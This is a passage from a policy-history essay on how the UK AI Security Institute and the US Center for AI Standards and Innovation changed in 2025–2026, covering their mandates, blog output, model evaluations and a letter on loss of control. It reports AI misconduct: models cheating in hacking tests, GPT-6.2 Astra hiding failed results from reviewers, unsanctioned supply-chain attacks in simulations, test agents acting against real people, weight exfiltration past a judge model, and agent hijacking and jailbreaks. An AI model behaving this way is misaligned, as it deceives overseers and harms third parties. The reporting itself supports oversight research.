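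This function restored some of the work the administration had otherwise dropped. Testing whether a foreign model promotes its government's views involves asking it political questions and judging whether the answers are slanted, which is a way of measuring bias. A search for "covert, malicious behavior" would use some of the same techniques whether a foreign programmer had planted the behaviour or it had emerged by accident in training. The centre could therefore have kept some of the skills it needed to study loss of control, even though the department had told it to look for hidden behaviour only in adversaries' systems.

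The department listed the defence, energy and homeland security departments, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies as partners in developing and carrying out evaluations. Most of these partners were already on the TRAINS Taskforce, which had included the Pentagon and the National Security Agency since November 2024, but the new list covered the intelligence agencies as a whole. The department did not give the centre any role in approving AI for military use.

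The last function was unlike any of the institute's earlier duties as a testing laboratory. The centre would represent American interests abroad to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, and work with another part of NIST to ensure "U.S. dominance" of international AI standards. Vance had made the same complaint in Paris about foreign regulation.

### National security as pretext and as test

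The centre's new name contained neither "safety" nor "security". In the statement, "safety" appeared only in the institute's old name, while "national security" appeared four times.

Lutnick used the phrase "national security" in two opposite ways within three sentences. He complained that censorship and regulations had "been used under the guise of national security" and promised that "these standards" would no longer limit innovators. He then said the centre would make sure commercial AI systems "remain secure to our national security standards". Carvao (2025), writing for Harvard Kennedy School the next day, called this "somewhat contradictory language".

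Lutnick did not name the rules he meant. They can't have been the institute's, because it had no power to make any. The best candidate is Biden's requirement, based on a national defence law, that companies report on their most powerful models, but Trump had already revoked that requirement in January. If Lutnick meant that requirement, the two sentences are compatible, because companies could volunteer for security tests without facing compulsory rules in the name of security. The word "censorship" is harder to explain, but it may refer to the government's work on bias, which the memorandum had brought into the institute's voluntary testing "as appropriate".

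### What the department kept, dropped and added

The table compares Lutnick's June list with the duties Biden gave the institute in October 2024. "Dropped" means only that a duty is missing from Lutnick's list. A press release is much shorter than a presidential memorandum, so the centre may have kept some duties that the department did not mention.

| Duty | October 2024 | June 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
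| Main government contact for AI developers | Yes | Yes | Kept |
| Voluntary, unclassified tests for hacking, biological and chemical risks | Yes, before and after release | Yes, with no timing given | Kept |
| Measuring models' general abilities | Science, mathematics, coding and reasoning | Capabilities of American and adversary systems | Kept |
| Guidance for developers | Dangerous capabilities, misuse, safeguards and risk management | Security of AI systems | Kept, but probably narrower |
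| Joint work with defence, energy and homeland security | Yes | Yes, and with the intelligence agencies as a whole | Kept |
| Tests of system autonomy | Yes | Not listed | Dropped |
| Bias, privacy and free expression in testing | "As appropriate" | Not listed | Dropped |
| Guidance on harassment, impersonation and other societal risks | Yes | Not listed | Dropped |
| Passing on warnings and recommended fixes to developers | Yes | Not listed | Dropped |
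| Yearly report to the president on test results | Yes | Not listed | Dropped |
| Assessing foreign AI and international competition | No | Yes | New |
| Looking for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' AI | No | Yes | New |
| Opposing foreign regulation and seeking dominance of standards | No | Yes | New |

The dropped duty to share test findings with developers matters less than the dropped yearly report. A centre with testing agreements would normally tell a developer what it had found, whether or not a press release required it. The yearly report would have gone to the president and other agencies rather than the public, but officials would have had to write down their conclusions.

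The table omits one provision of the memorandum, the exclusion of AI for the government's own national security use, because it limited the institute's duties. The American Civil Liberties Union complained at the time that the memorandum left national security agencies "to police themselves", as Parrish and colleagues reported. Lutnick's department neither repeated the exclusion nor cancelled it. This is the place to look for the start of any co-option by defence, because nothing in the centre's published list of functions now rules out an instruction to judge military systems, although the list contains no such instruction.

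### How observers read the change

Opinions published that summer mostly depended on which part of Lutnick's list the writer looked at. Carvao's view grew more critical. On 4 June he thought the announcement confirmed the administration's commitment to standards, with the emphasis moving from safety to "secure innovation". A month later, Carvao (2025) described the new name as the mark of "a deeper change in national priorities", away from reducing long-term risks and answering to the public, and towards innovation, speed and global competitiveness.

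The table supports much of this. The department dropped autonomy, the risk most closely tied to long-term worries, and all three new functions concern foreign rivals or foreign rules. The claim about public accountability has less support, since the institute's main reporting duty had been to the president. Carvao's contrast also makes the Biden period look less competitive than it was. Biden had named American leadership in AI as a core aim of the memorandum, and Kelly had argued in 2024 that safety would speed up innovation. The June change made competing with other countries part of the centre's own job.

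Others stressed how much had survived. MacKenzie thought the centre was continuing the old institute's core mission, and the first five rows of the table support this, since they cover nearly everything the institute had done in its published tests. MeriTalk wrote that Lutnick had indicated that the new name "won't abandon safety concerns". That is fair for misuse, but too generous for safety as Biden used the word, because the list omits accidents and unintended behaviour. NIST made the change sound smaller still when it briefed its advisory committee on 10 June. It described the centre's role as industry's contact and its place inside the agency, but its slides left out Lutnick's remark about censorship and the work against foreign regulation.

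Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) described a pivot "toward national security and deregulation". A pivot toward national security is hard to defend, because that was the institute's stated initial focus a year earlier and Biden's deadlines were for national security tests. "Deregulation" fits only the centre's new task of opposing rules abroad, since the institute had never regulated anyone in the US and Lutnick had none of its rules to repeal.

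That task also worried critics outside the US domestic debate. *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable Tech Innovators*, in Tech Policy Press, complained that the centre seemed interested in "capture" instead of collaboration with other countries, which put the international network of AI safety institutes in doubt. The article conceded that the old institute had also been a place for America to "flex its dominance". This row of the table best supports the co-option explanation, because American AI companies benefit directly when their government resists foreign rules. The task also gives the centre a conflict of interest that the old institute did not have. If its scientists publish evidence that an American model is dangerous, a foreign regulator can cite it to justify the kind of rule the centre is supposed to oppose.

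## 2025 and 2026: what the UK institute did under its new name

Three months after Kyle's speech in Munich, the AI Security Institute published *Our Research Agenda*, a detailed account of what it planned to study. The agenda covers six areas of risk, most of which go back to 2023.

| Founding priority, 2023 | Place in the May 2025 agenda | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Cyber misuse | Continued |
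| Chemical and biological weapons | Dual-use science | Continued, with no details given |
| Safeguards and protection of models | Safeguard analysis | Continued |
| Loss of control | Autonomous systems | Continued |
| Manipulation and psychological effects | Human influence | Continued |
| Wider effects on society | Societal resilience | Expanded |
| Bias and discrimination | None | Dropped |
| Not a founding priority | Criminal misuse | New |

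AISI wrote that it chose to study risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, especially those that the most advanced models make worse. It kept loss of control on its research agenda for those reasons. Its researchers planned to study whether models could get around the controls on them and how likely they were to try.

That spring, AISI published RepliBench, a set of 50 tasks covering the abilities a model would need to copy itself across the internet. In one task, a model has to smuggle out another model's weights while doing a legitimate job, without being detected by a language model that acts as judge.

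To map the ways control could fail, AISI adapted two techniques from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. In fault tree analysis, engineers start from an accident and work backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. In system-theoretic process analysis, they treat accidents as failures of control and look for situations in which an instruction, or the lack of one, would be dangerous. A month earlier, Khlaaf and West had complained that people who compare superintelligent AI to nuclear weapons ignore the methods of nuclear safety. AISI planned to use some of those methods, but for catastrophic risks rather than the military systems that most worried Khlaaf and West.

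AISI called societal resilience a new activity for 2025, although Hogarth had announced work on it a year earlier. The work covers harm to people's health or security from unreliable AI outputs, and the danger of building AI into critical national infrastructure. These are accidents, with no attacker. AISI was therefore planning to study a kind of harm that its April 2024 tests had left out, even though its new name suggests protection from malicious people.

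Bias is the one founding topic without an obvious successor. AISI's 2024 bias experiment tested whether a model gave richer and poorer teenagers different career advice. AISI was still interested in career advice in 2025, but it now wanted to know whether people who asked a model about health, relationships or careers ended up better or worse off. A study of average wellbeing could miss discrimination if the advice helped most people a little.

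### What AISI published before and after

The AI Security Institute's blog gives a rough measure of what the institute worked on, as opposed to what it planned. It lists 97 posts from 5 February 2024 to 26 October 2026, 25 from before the renaming and 72 from after. The table puts each post under one main subject, judged by its title and one-line summary.

| Main subject | Before (25 posts) | After (72 posts) |
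|---|---|---|
| Hacking and cyber defence | 1 | 9 |
| Chemical and biological risks | 0 | 2 |
| Safeguards and attacks on models | 1 | 6 |
| Crime, including fraud and child abuse images | 0 | 3 |
| Loss of control, alignment and oversight | 2 | 18 |
| Effects on people and society | 2 | 8 |
| Bias and discrimination | 0 | 0 |
| Test methods and software | 6 | 11 |
| Combined tests, partnerships and news | 13 | 15 |

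Loss of control rose from 8% of posts to 25%. The top four rows, which are security topics in Kyle's sense, rose from 8% to 28%. Part of this growth comes from a change in how AISI published. Its early model reports covered several risks in one post, so they fall into the last row, but from 2025 it often gave a single risk its own post. The mix of subjects after February 2025 is therefore more informative than the comparison with the year before.

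Loss of control is the largest subject in that mix, with 18 posts, twice as many as hacking. Some of the 18 are hard to classify, such as one about models that cheat in tests, but the subject would still be the largest if five of them belonged elsewhere. AISI's work on loss of control includes model alignment, how models behave in simulations and methods of overseeing AI systems.

The count has serious limits. It gives a short announcement the same weight as a year of research, and it leaves out classified work and any paper without a blog post. It also misses topics covered within longer documents. For example, AISI published its experiment on biased career advice in February 2024 as part of a general account of its approach to testing, so the table shows zero for bias in the period when AISI studied it. The count could also have missed similar work after February 2025, where the table again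 shows zero, though ministers had by then told AISI not to focus on bias.

The count has faults, but it is enough to reject the early reading that AISI had stopped caring about loss of control. It is also evidence against a strong version of the realignment explanation, because an institute that wanted to please an administration tired of safety would have been unlikely to make loss of control its most frequent subject.

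The Frontier AI Trends Report, AISI's other large publication of 2025, came out in December and drew on two years of evaluations. Roughly half of that period fell before the renaming in February 2025, so AISI evidently regarded its tests from before and after the change as parts of one programme.

### Open and closed models

In July 2026 AISI tested leading AI models on hacking tasks, comparing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, with closed models, which stay on their developers' servers. It found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

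The gap matters because safeguards work much better on closed models. The developer of a closed model can watch how customers use it and block dangerous requests. Once a model's weights are public, as AISI pointed out in its agenda, users can train the refusals away. If a closed model gains a dangerous hacking ability in January, AISI's estimate suggests that an open model will have the same ability sometime between May and August, so defenders have roughly until then to prepare.

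The research group Epoch AI made a separate estimate using its own index of cyber ability and a newer open model, GLM-5.3. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a gap of six to seven months. This overlaps with AISI's range but gives less reason to think that open models are catching up.

The closed models were also improving quickly. AISI tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete on their own. It had found that this length was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 newer models had cut the doubling time to less than five months, according to Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. At the newer rate, the length grows more than fivefold a year, up from a little under threefold. AISI cautioned that the measurements came from a narrow set of tasks.

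Ministers and businesses followed this work. In April 2026 the government warned business leaders about AI-enabled attacks in an open letter. techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) noted that AISI had found Anthropic's Mythos substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model it had tested before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated multi-step attacks from start to finish.

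All of this is security work by any definition, and AISI had planned most of it in 2023. This work is the best support for Hogarth's claim that the new name described what the institute was already doing.

### Persuasion, voters and work

The persuasion research is much harder to fit under the new name. On 4 December 2025, *Science* published a study in which AISI ran large-scale experiments on how conversational AI persuades people and what makes it more persuasive. A persuasive chatbot can do harm even when no criminal or hostile state is involved, for example when a company uses it to sell something or a political campaign uses it legally.

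In the agenda, AISI divided the subject into three dangers: open persuasion and deception, emotional bonds that leave users vulnerable, and influence too subtle for people to notice. It mostly studies them through experiments with human volunteers. In one experiment, a guessing game, a "detective" chats with another player and tries to guess that player's gender. The other player has instructions either to be honest or to deceive. A chatbot can take either role, so the researchers can measure how well it reads people and how well it fools them.

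AISI gave some security reasons for this research. A model that can manipulate people could help a hacker trick an employee into revealing a password, and a model might need to deceive its operators to escape their control. But those reasons don't cover everything the team has published. In September 2025 it reported on a large study of voters who use chatbots to look up political information, and on whether the chatbots misinform them. Ministers had said in February that AISI would not focus on freedom of speech, and this study comes closer to that subject than anything in Kyle's Munich speech did.

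Other posts cover models that flatter their users, whether chatbots disclose that they are AI, and the tasks people give to AI agents. In February 2026 AISI published a pilot study, conducted with the government's new Future of Work Unit, on how much AI raises workers' productivity. The study is more relevant to the government's growth plan than to safety or security.

The societal work therefore continued and probably grew. AISI now presented it as a matter of influence and resilience instead of fairness. This change is fairly easy to reconcile with the continuity explanation, but the new name doesn't describe this part of the programme.

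### The crime team and the defence laboratory

Since February 2025, AISI has published a fair amount about its criminal misuse team and almost nothing about its partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory.

The crime team worked with the Home Office, law enforcement and national security officials to identify how criminals might use AI. With government partners, AISI wrote a set of requests for technical help with crime. One was for guidance on embezzling from a company without the auditors noticing. The researchers reworded the requests many times, sent them to various models, and had another language model grade each answer as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal. A model that gave many substantial answers had weak refusal training.

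AISI acknowledged that this test was limited to text and to one question at a time, and that it measured whether a model complied, not whether the answer would have helped a criminal. AISI planned to follow it with uplift studies on human participants.

Three blog posts followed. The first, in mid-2025, introduced the team's work. The second, that December, described how AISI was tackling AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The third, in early 2026, presented a method for measuring how models assist in three fraud and cybercrime scenarios. AISI's summaries of the posts describe approaches but give no results for particular models. The team has produced methods, but its effect on crime, or even on developers' safeguards, is hard to judge.

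The agenda lists the defence laboratory among the partners that help AISI understand existing threats. Kyle had said that the two bodies worked together on dual-use science, the only one of the six areas that AISI declined to describe. AISI said its work was too sensitive for it to publish all its methods and aims. The laboratory appears in none of the 97 blog titles and summaries. AISI has been more open about its work with the National Cyber Security Centre, which includes a post on how people should report flaws in AI safeguards and another on using AI for cyber defence.

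The two posts on biology came out on the same day in October 2026. In one, AISI tested whether developers can make open protein models safer by removing dangerous material from the training data. This worked selectively, but users could sometimes undo it with further training. In the other, AISI tested whether coding agents could rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. If they could, restricting access to the originals would be less useful. Both posts are about misuse and have no obvious connection to the armed forces.

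The public record neither confirms nor rules out AI Now's view that the partnership marks a turn towards frontier AI for defence. The secrecy has an innocent explanation, since a detailed test for knowledge of chemical weapons could help someone build one. But critics have no published details to check, and AISI has disclosed less about this partnership than about any other, although it worried them most.

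### Grants, budget, staff and leaders

AISI has also funded research outside government. In October 2024 it opened a programme on systemic AI safety, roughly the resilience of society to AI, offering up to £200,000 per project. In April 2025 it announced the 20 winners, whose grants could total at most £4 million. A larger programme, the Alignment Project, funds alignment research. AISI announced the first 60 projects in February 2026, by which time new partners had brought the programme's total funding to £27 million.

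That £27 million is more than six times the maximum for the resilience grants, though not all of it is AISI's own money. Alignment is the part of AI safety that has least to do with criminals and spies. A government that wanted to limit AISI to security in the everyday sense would have had no reason to support an alignment fund of this size.

AISI appears better funded than its American counterpart. According to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), the US centre receives about $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, which implies roughly $80 million for AISI. The latest Budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. AISI will presumably receive some of this, but the announcement has no separate figure for it.

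In May 2024 AISI had just over 30 researchers. The AI Security Institute now has more than 100 technical staff and says it is growing quickly.

Adam Beaumont was the institute's director in December 2025, but by November 2026 the directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. Jade Leung, chief technology officer since 2024, left that post for personal reasons at the end of September 2026 and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

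Leung had also been the prime minister's adviser on AI while she was AISI's chief technology officer, working on public services, national security and economic growth. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, thanked her in the same sentence for building up AISI, for an AI deal with Ukraine and for setting up "AI Growth Zones" around the country. Leung's two jobs blurred the separation that ministers had made in 2023 between testing AI and promoting it. They blurred it more than the agreement with Anthropic had, because one of the people in charge of finding models' dangers was also helping the government expand the industry. This doesn't mean she softened any result, but an independent evaluator would normally avoid such an arrangement.

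AISI's formal place in government has become unclear. Its website still describes it as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. But the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee scrutinises a department of the same name, so ministers seem to have reorganised government departments without AISI updating its website. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government's work, announced Leung's new post.

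### Agreements with developers

AISI continued to work with Anthropic after the February 2025 agreement, and it made or extended arrangements with several other companies:

- OpenAI and Anthropic have let AISI help them improve the security of their models. AISI described these collaborations in September 2025 and stressed that they were voluntary.
- Google DeepMind signed a memorandum on joint research in December 2025, which expanded an existing partnership.
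- ElevenLabs, which makes artificial voices, agreed in February 2026 to explore the security and social effects of voice AI.
- Microsoft agreed in May 2026 to work with AISI on testing for high-risk capabilities, on safeguards and on the resilience of society.

Two of the four arrangements cover social effects as well as security, so companies seem to have been as willing as AISI to discuss social effects.

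Rishi Sunak, AISI's founder, said in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". Under voluntary agreements, however, the companies still decide whether to give AISI access to their models. For 17 days in autumn 2026, AISI lost early access to new American models after the White House asked developers to withhold them.

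AISI has a good record of publishing results its partners would rather not see. In September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. It also investigated similar behaviour by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In July it reported that models had cheated in each of its tests of hacking ability. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit its pre-release evaluations with finding dozens of vulnerabilities.

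AISI also disclosed that, during a routine hacking test, AI agents it was running took "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations. It investigated the incident and tightened the security of its test environment.

AISI has also been more open about foreign models than Kyle's speech in Munich suggested it would be. In July 2026 it published its findings on DeepSeek V4-Pro and a joint assessment, with the US centre, of Kimi K3, another open model. This evidence is limited because nobody outside government can tell what AISI has held back. But an institute captured by industry would probably not have published the GPT-6 Astra result.

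Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to depend less on early access. They suggest that it help set requirements for the British firms that test AI for critical infrastructure, so that the national accreditation body could certify those firms. They also warn that turning AISI into a research funder would stretch its staff, though the alignment grants have arguably already made it one. If ministers adopted the certification idea, AISI would move closer to approving systems, which it has always declined to do, but its standards would apply to the testers and not directly to any model.

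### The measures of 12 October 2026

By autumn 2026 the government was treating loss of control over AI as a matter of national defence. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes several measures the government announced on 12 October.

The most concrete measure was the expansion of two pilot schemes that had used frontier AI to find weaknesses in the government's own computer systems. The pilots had helped to identify and fix more than 1,000 weaknesses. AISI was also testing the latest generation of models, after working with developers and the US government.

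The other measures were mostly promises to explore options. Ministers would explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as hospitals and utilities, to protect those services from new AI risks, expressly including loss of control. AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre would work out how the government should respond to an incident involving AI agents, since such an incident could spread faster and further than the emergencies governments usually plan for. Ministers would also consider how organisations should report near misses.

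Narayan told developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks, but he had no power to enforce this.

The press release about AISI's new name did not mention loss of control. Twenty months later, ministers were considering protection against it in a cyber security law. By then the name described AISI's work better, partly because the government had started using "security" to cover machines that act on their own as well as people who misuse them.

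### The letter of 29 November 2026

The government's language became even stronger at the end of November, when AISI's directors wrote to Andy Burnham, prime minister since July. The next day Burnham read parts of the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. He published the full text that afternoon.

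De Zoete and Burnikell told him that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. They said it was highly uncertain how far this would go, and whether AI could eventually build better AI without human involvement, which people in the field call recursive self-improvement. They also believed, with great uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

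They wrote that current safety techniques, which are supposed to prevent this, have "significant limitations", and that no reliable evidence shows the techniques will be good enough for much more capable systems, as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports. Nobody knows how to make sure that a model always does what its developers intend.

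*UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) lists some of the evidence in the letter. Anthropic had reported that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at about twice its researchers' pay, not counting shares. In AISI's own tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had hidden failed results from reviewers.

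Some reports made the letter sound more confident than the passages Burnham read out. The Straits Times attributed to AISI the statement that self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". Burnham makes that remark himself in the transcript published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), just after quoting the directors' more cautious sentence.

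Burnham responded with a plan for Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. He wanted other governments to sign a "Manchester Compact" based on four principles: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and the use of AI for good. He also set up a Cabinet committee on AI, with himself as chair. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published by the Prime Minister's Office, said that AISI would publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 met in Miami in December, and that other countries could draw on its expertise. His office described the compact as an agreement on "AI safety", although ministers had removed the word "safety" from the institute's name.

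The letter supports the continuity explanation on the point that matters most, loss of control. This was one of AISI's four founding priorities, and AISI was still warning about it three years later with far more evidence. Kyle's statement to the UK Parliament in February 2025 had allowed for this. But the letter also makes "security" seem an odd choice of name, because the danger that de Zoete and Burnikell describe can arise without a criminal or a hostile state, and it falls under "AI safety" as AISI's founding paper defines it.

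Britain was now openly at odds with Washington, which the realignment explanation does not easily account for. Trump had written in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Even if Kyle chose the new name to please the Trump administration, AISI still pursued a subject the administration disliked.

Domestic politics may still explain why the public saw the letter. Burnham had already promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20's agenda, and he asked AISI to publish its warning on the day he launched his plan. Days earlier, a cyber-attack apparently carried out with AI tools had forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline. He had political reasons to publicise a frightening letter, so its publication is weak evidence of AISI's independence. The research behind it is better evidence, because 13 of AISI's 18 posts on loss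 of control came out before Burnham took office in July 2026.

The letter is also some evidence against co-option by industry, since telling the prime minister that developers have no reliable way to control their products does little to help them. But this evidence is weaker than it first appears, because some developers were giving similar warnings. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called on governments in September to "pace the frontier", and Burnham told the committee that people in the leading laboratories had said intervention was needed. AISI could also benefit, since Burnham's plan would give it more work and influence. Its publications about GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5 are a stronger test of co-option because they concern named products.

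The letter is only indirectly relevant to co-option for defence. The passages that Burnham and the press quoted are about AI development in general, not what armed forces should buy. They would still be awkward for anyone who wanted to use AISI's reputation to hurry a model into service. A duty holder at the Ministry of Defence who has doubts about the model can now quote the government's own experts in support of rejecting it, which is close to the opposite of the "clean chit" that Khlaaf feared.

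## 2025 and 2026: what the US centre tested and published

In July 2025, less than two months after Lutnick renamed the US centre, the Trump administration gave it a much longer list of work. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) includes the centre in more than a dozen recommendations. Under the plan, it should:

- test American frontier models, together with their developers, for hacking ability and for help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
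- evaluate Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points, and look for backdoors in adversaries' AI
- publish guidelines that federal agencies can use to evaluate AI for their own purposes, and bring evaluators together at least twice a year
- help developers protect their models from hackers and disloyal staff
- work with defence and intelligence agencies on research, standards and intelligence about foreign AI projects

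The testing tasks largely repeat Lutnick's June list, which left out anything resembling loss of control. The research is new: the White House now wanted the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, to lead a programme on interpretability, AI control and resistance to attack, with the centre as a partner. It reasoned that advanced models are hard to predict and therefore hard to use where lives are at stake. People who worry about loss of control want much the same research, but for a different reason.

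The White House told NIST to delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its general framework for managing AI risks, but required the centre to measure the political slant of Chinese models.

### Tests of American models

By May 2026 the centre had signed new testing agreements with developers, but it has published little of its more than 40 evaluations. Those it published under its second name mainly compared Chinese models with American ones.

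CAISI published some of its figures on how well American models can hack in the appendix to a report on a Chinese model, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). One of the tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. The score depends on how many of 16 capabilities the attack achieves, such as crashing the engine or running any code the attacker likes. Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57%, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 41%, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 38% and GLM-5.2 21%.

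These scores measure danger as well as quality. For the capability tests, the centre used versions of the three American models with some of their safeguards disabled. The centre is supposed to oppose foreign regulation. It still published the scores, but in a report about how far a Chinese model lagged behind. The old institute's joint report of November 2024 was about an American model.

### The DeepSeek evaluation

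On 30 September 2025 the centre released its best-known publication, a 69-page comparison of American models with those of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the centre tested three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) against OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, including public ones and others it had built privately with universities and other federal agencies.

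In the security test for jailbreaking, the researchers made overtly malicious requests using a common jailbreak. In the test for hijacking, a model working as an agent on a user's task came across instructions from an attacker. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details, all in a simulation.

The centre wrote its own questions for the political test because no standard test existed, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek*. It asked 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

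The table gives the main results. The scores for hacking, software and science come from a later evaluation in which CAISI listed them again.

| Part | Main result | Relation to the institute's 2024 work |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking (Cybench) | GPT-5 74%, DeepSeek V3.1 40% | Same subject |
| Software engineering (SWE-bench Verified) | Opus 4 67%, V3.1 55% | Same subject |
| Science (GPQA) | GPT-5 87%, V3.1 79% | Biden's memorandum had asked for such measurements |
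| Jailbreaking | R1-0528 complied with 94% of requests, US models with 8% | Same subject |
| Agent hijacking | R1-0528 agents 12 times more likely to obey the attacker than US frontier models | New to the published tests, but about security |
| Cost | A US model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance | New, serves competition |
| Political narratives | DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Party narratives | New, serves competition |
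| Adoption | Downloads of DeepSeek models up nearly 1,000% since January 2025 | New, serves competition |

More than half of the table could have appeared in a report by the old institute. Agent hijacking matters to anyone who lets a model read their email, whichever country the model comes from. Cost and downloads are unrelated to whether a model is dangerous, although a flaw in a popular model could harm more people.

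The fourfold figure makes the political result look stronger than it is. In *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, Ticong (2025) reports that on one of the datasets, V3.1 agreed with misleading Party talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. The gap in English is small enough that a user would rarely notice it.

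Lutnick summed up the report by saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The centre's scores support the first claim only for closed American models. OpenAI's gpt-oss, an open model like DeepSeek's, did worse than V3.1 on six of the eight benchmarks that CAISI listed again, and better only on the two hacking tests. A start-up choosing between free models would care more about that comparison than about GPT-5's scores.

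### Criticism of the design

Eric Hartford, who makes open models with the refusals removed, called the report a "political hit piece". In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, he makes several complaints, some much better than others.

He is right that the centre didn't test American models for American bias. Its questions were only about China, so it could find out whether a model repeated Beijing's views but not whether another repeated Washington's. He also points out that the centre found no backdoors or spyware in the models. It found that they were easy to jailbreak, which he attributes to DeepSeek spending less on safety training. A developer's carelessness is a good reason to avoid its models for sensitive work, but it isn't evidence of sabotage by China.

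Hartford also accuses the centre of blurring the difference between DeepSeek's own service, which sends users' data to China, and downloaded copies, which don't. This is a fair criticism of Lutnick's sweeping conclusion. It is a poor criticism of the tests, because Ticong reports that the centre ran the models from downloaded weights, so the hijacking and jailbreaking results apply to downloaded copies too.

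The centre did compare DeepSeek with another open model, gpt-oss, so his claim that it compared DeepSeek with none is wrong. Testing others, such as Meta's Llama, would still have helped to show whether the weak safeguards were typical of open models at the time.

Finally, he objects that outsiders cannot reproduce results from private benchmarks. That is true, but a developer can train a model on a public test, deliberately or by accident, and the score is then a poor measure of the model's ability. The centre's next DeepSeek report contains good evidence of this trade-off.

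Politicians used the results quickly. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported that a lawmaker cited them in support of a ban on DeepSeek on government devices. The report was also good publicity for American developers, and it came from a body that tests their models. This supports the industry version of the co-option explanation. The support would be stronger if the centre had skewed the numbers, but its later reports make that unlikely.

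### Later evaluations of Chinese models

In December 2025 the centre reported on Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model was only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Its answers agreed with about 26% of Party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. The centre had expanded its question set, so these figures aren't comparable with those for DeepSeek.

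The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro by CAISI (2026), published that May, was about capability and cost. The centre estimated how far the model lagged with a method inspired by item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who answer questions of varying difficulty. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

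pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a task succeeds half the time. The centre finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then puts the abilities on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. A gap of 460 points multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

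V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months older. In DeepSeek's own results, it matched models only two months old. The choice of tests explains much of the difference. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, V4 Pro scored 74% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, the two scored 44% and 78%. The centre had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad.

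The centre also reported that V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, on five of seven benchmarks, a result that didn't suit Lutnick's message. V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

The July 2026 report on GLM-5.2 was also mixed. The centre tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, using the best ones for each model and situation, and none worked on GLM-5.2. The model resisted attacks that an automated system devised for it longer than other open models did, but not as long as the closed American ones. But it never refused to help with ten tasks that involved building software exploits, and it answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did. Like AISI, the centre warned that users can remove an open model's refusals.

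GLM-5.2 was as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, which was released about four months earlier. AISI's own tests that month put leading open models four to seven months behind on hacking. If the centre had exaggerated the American lead, its estimate should have been longer than AISI's.

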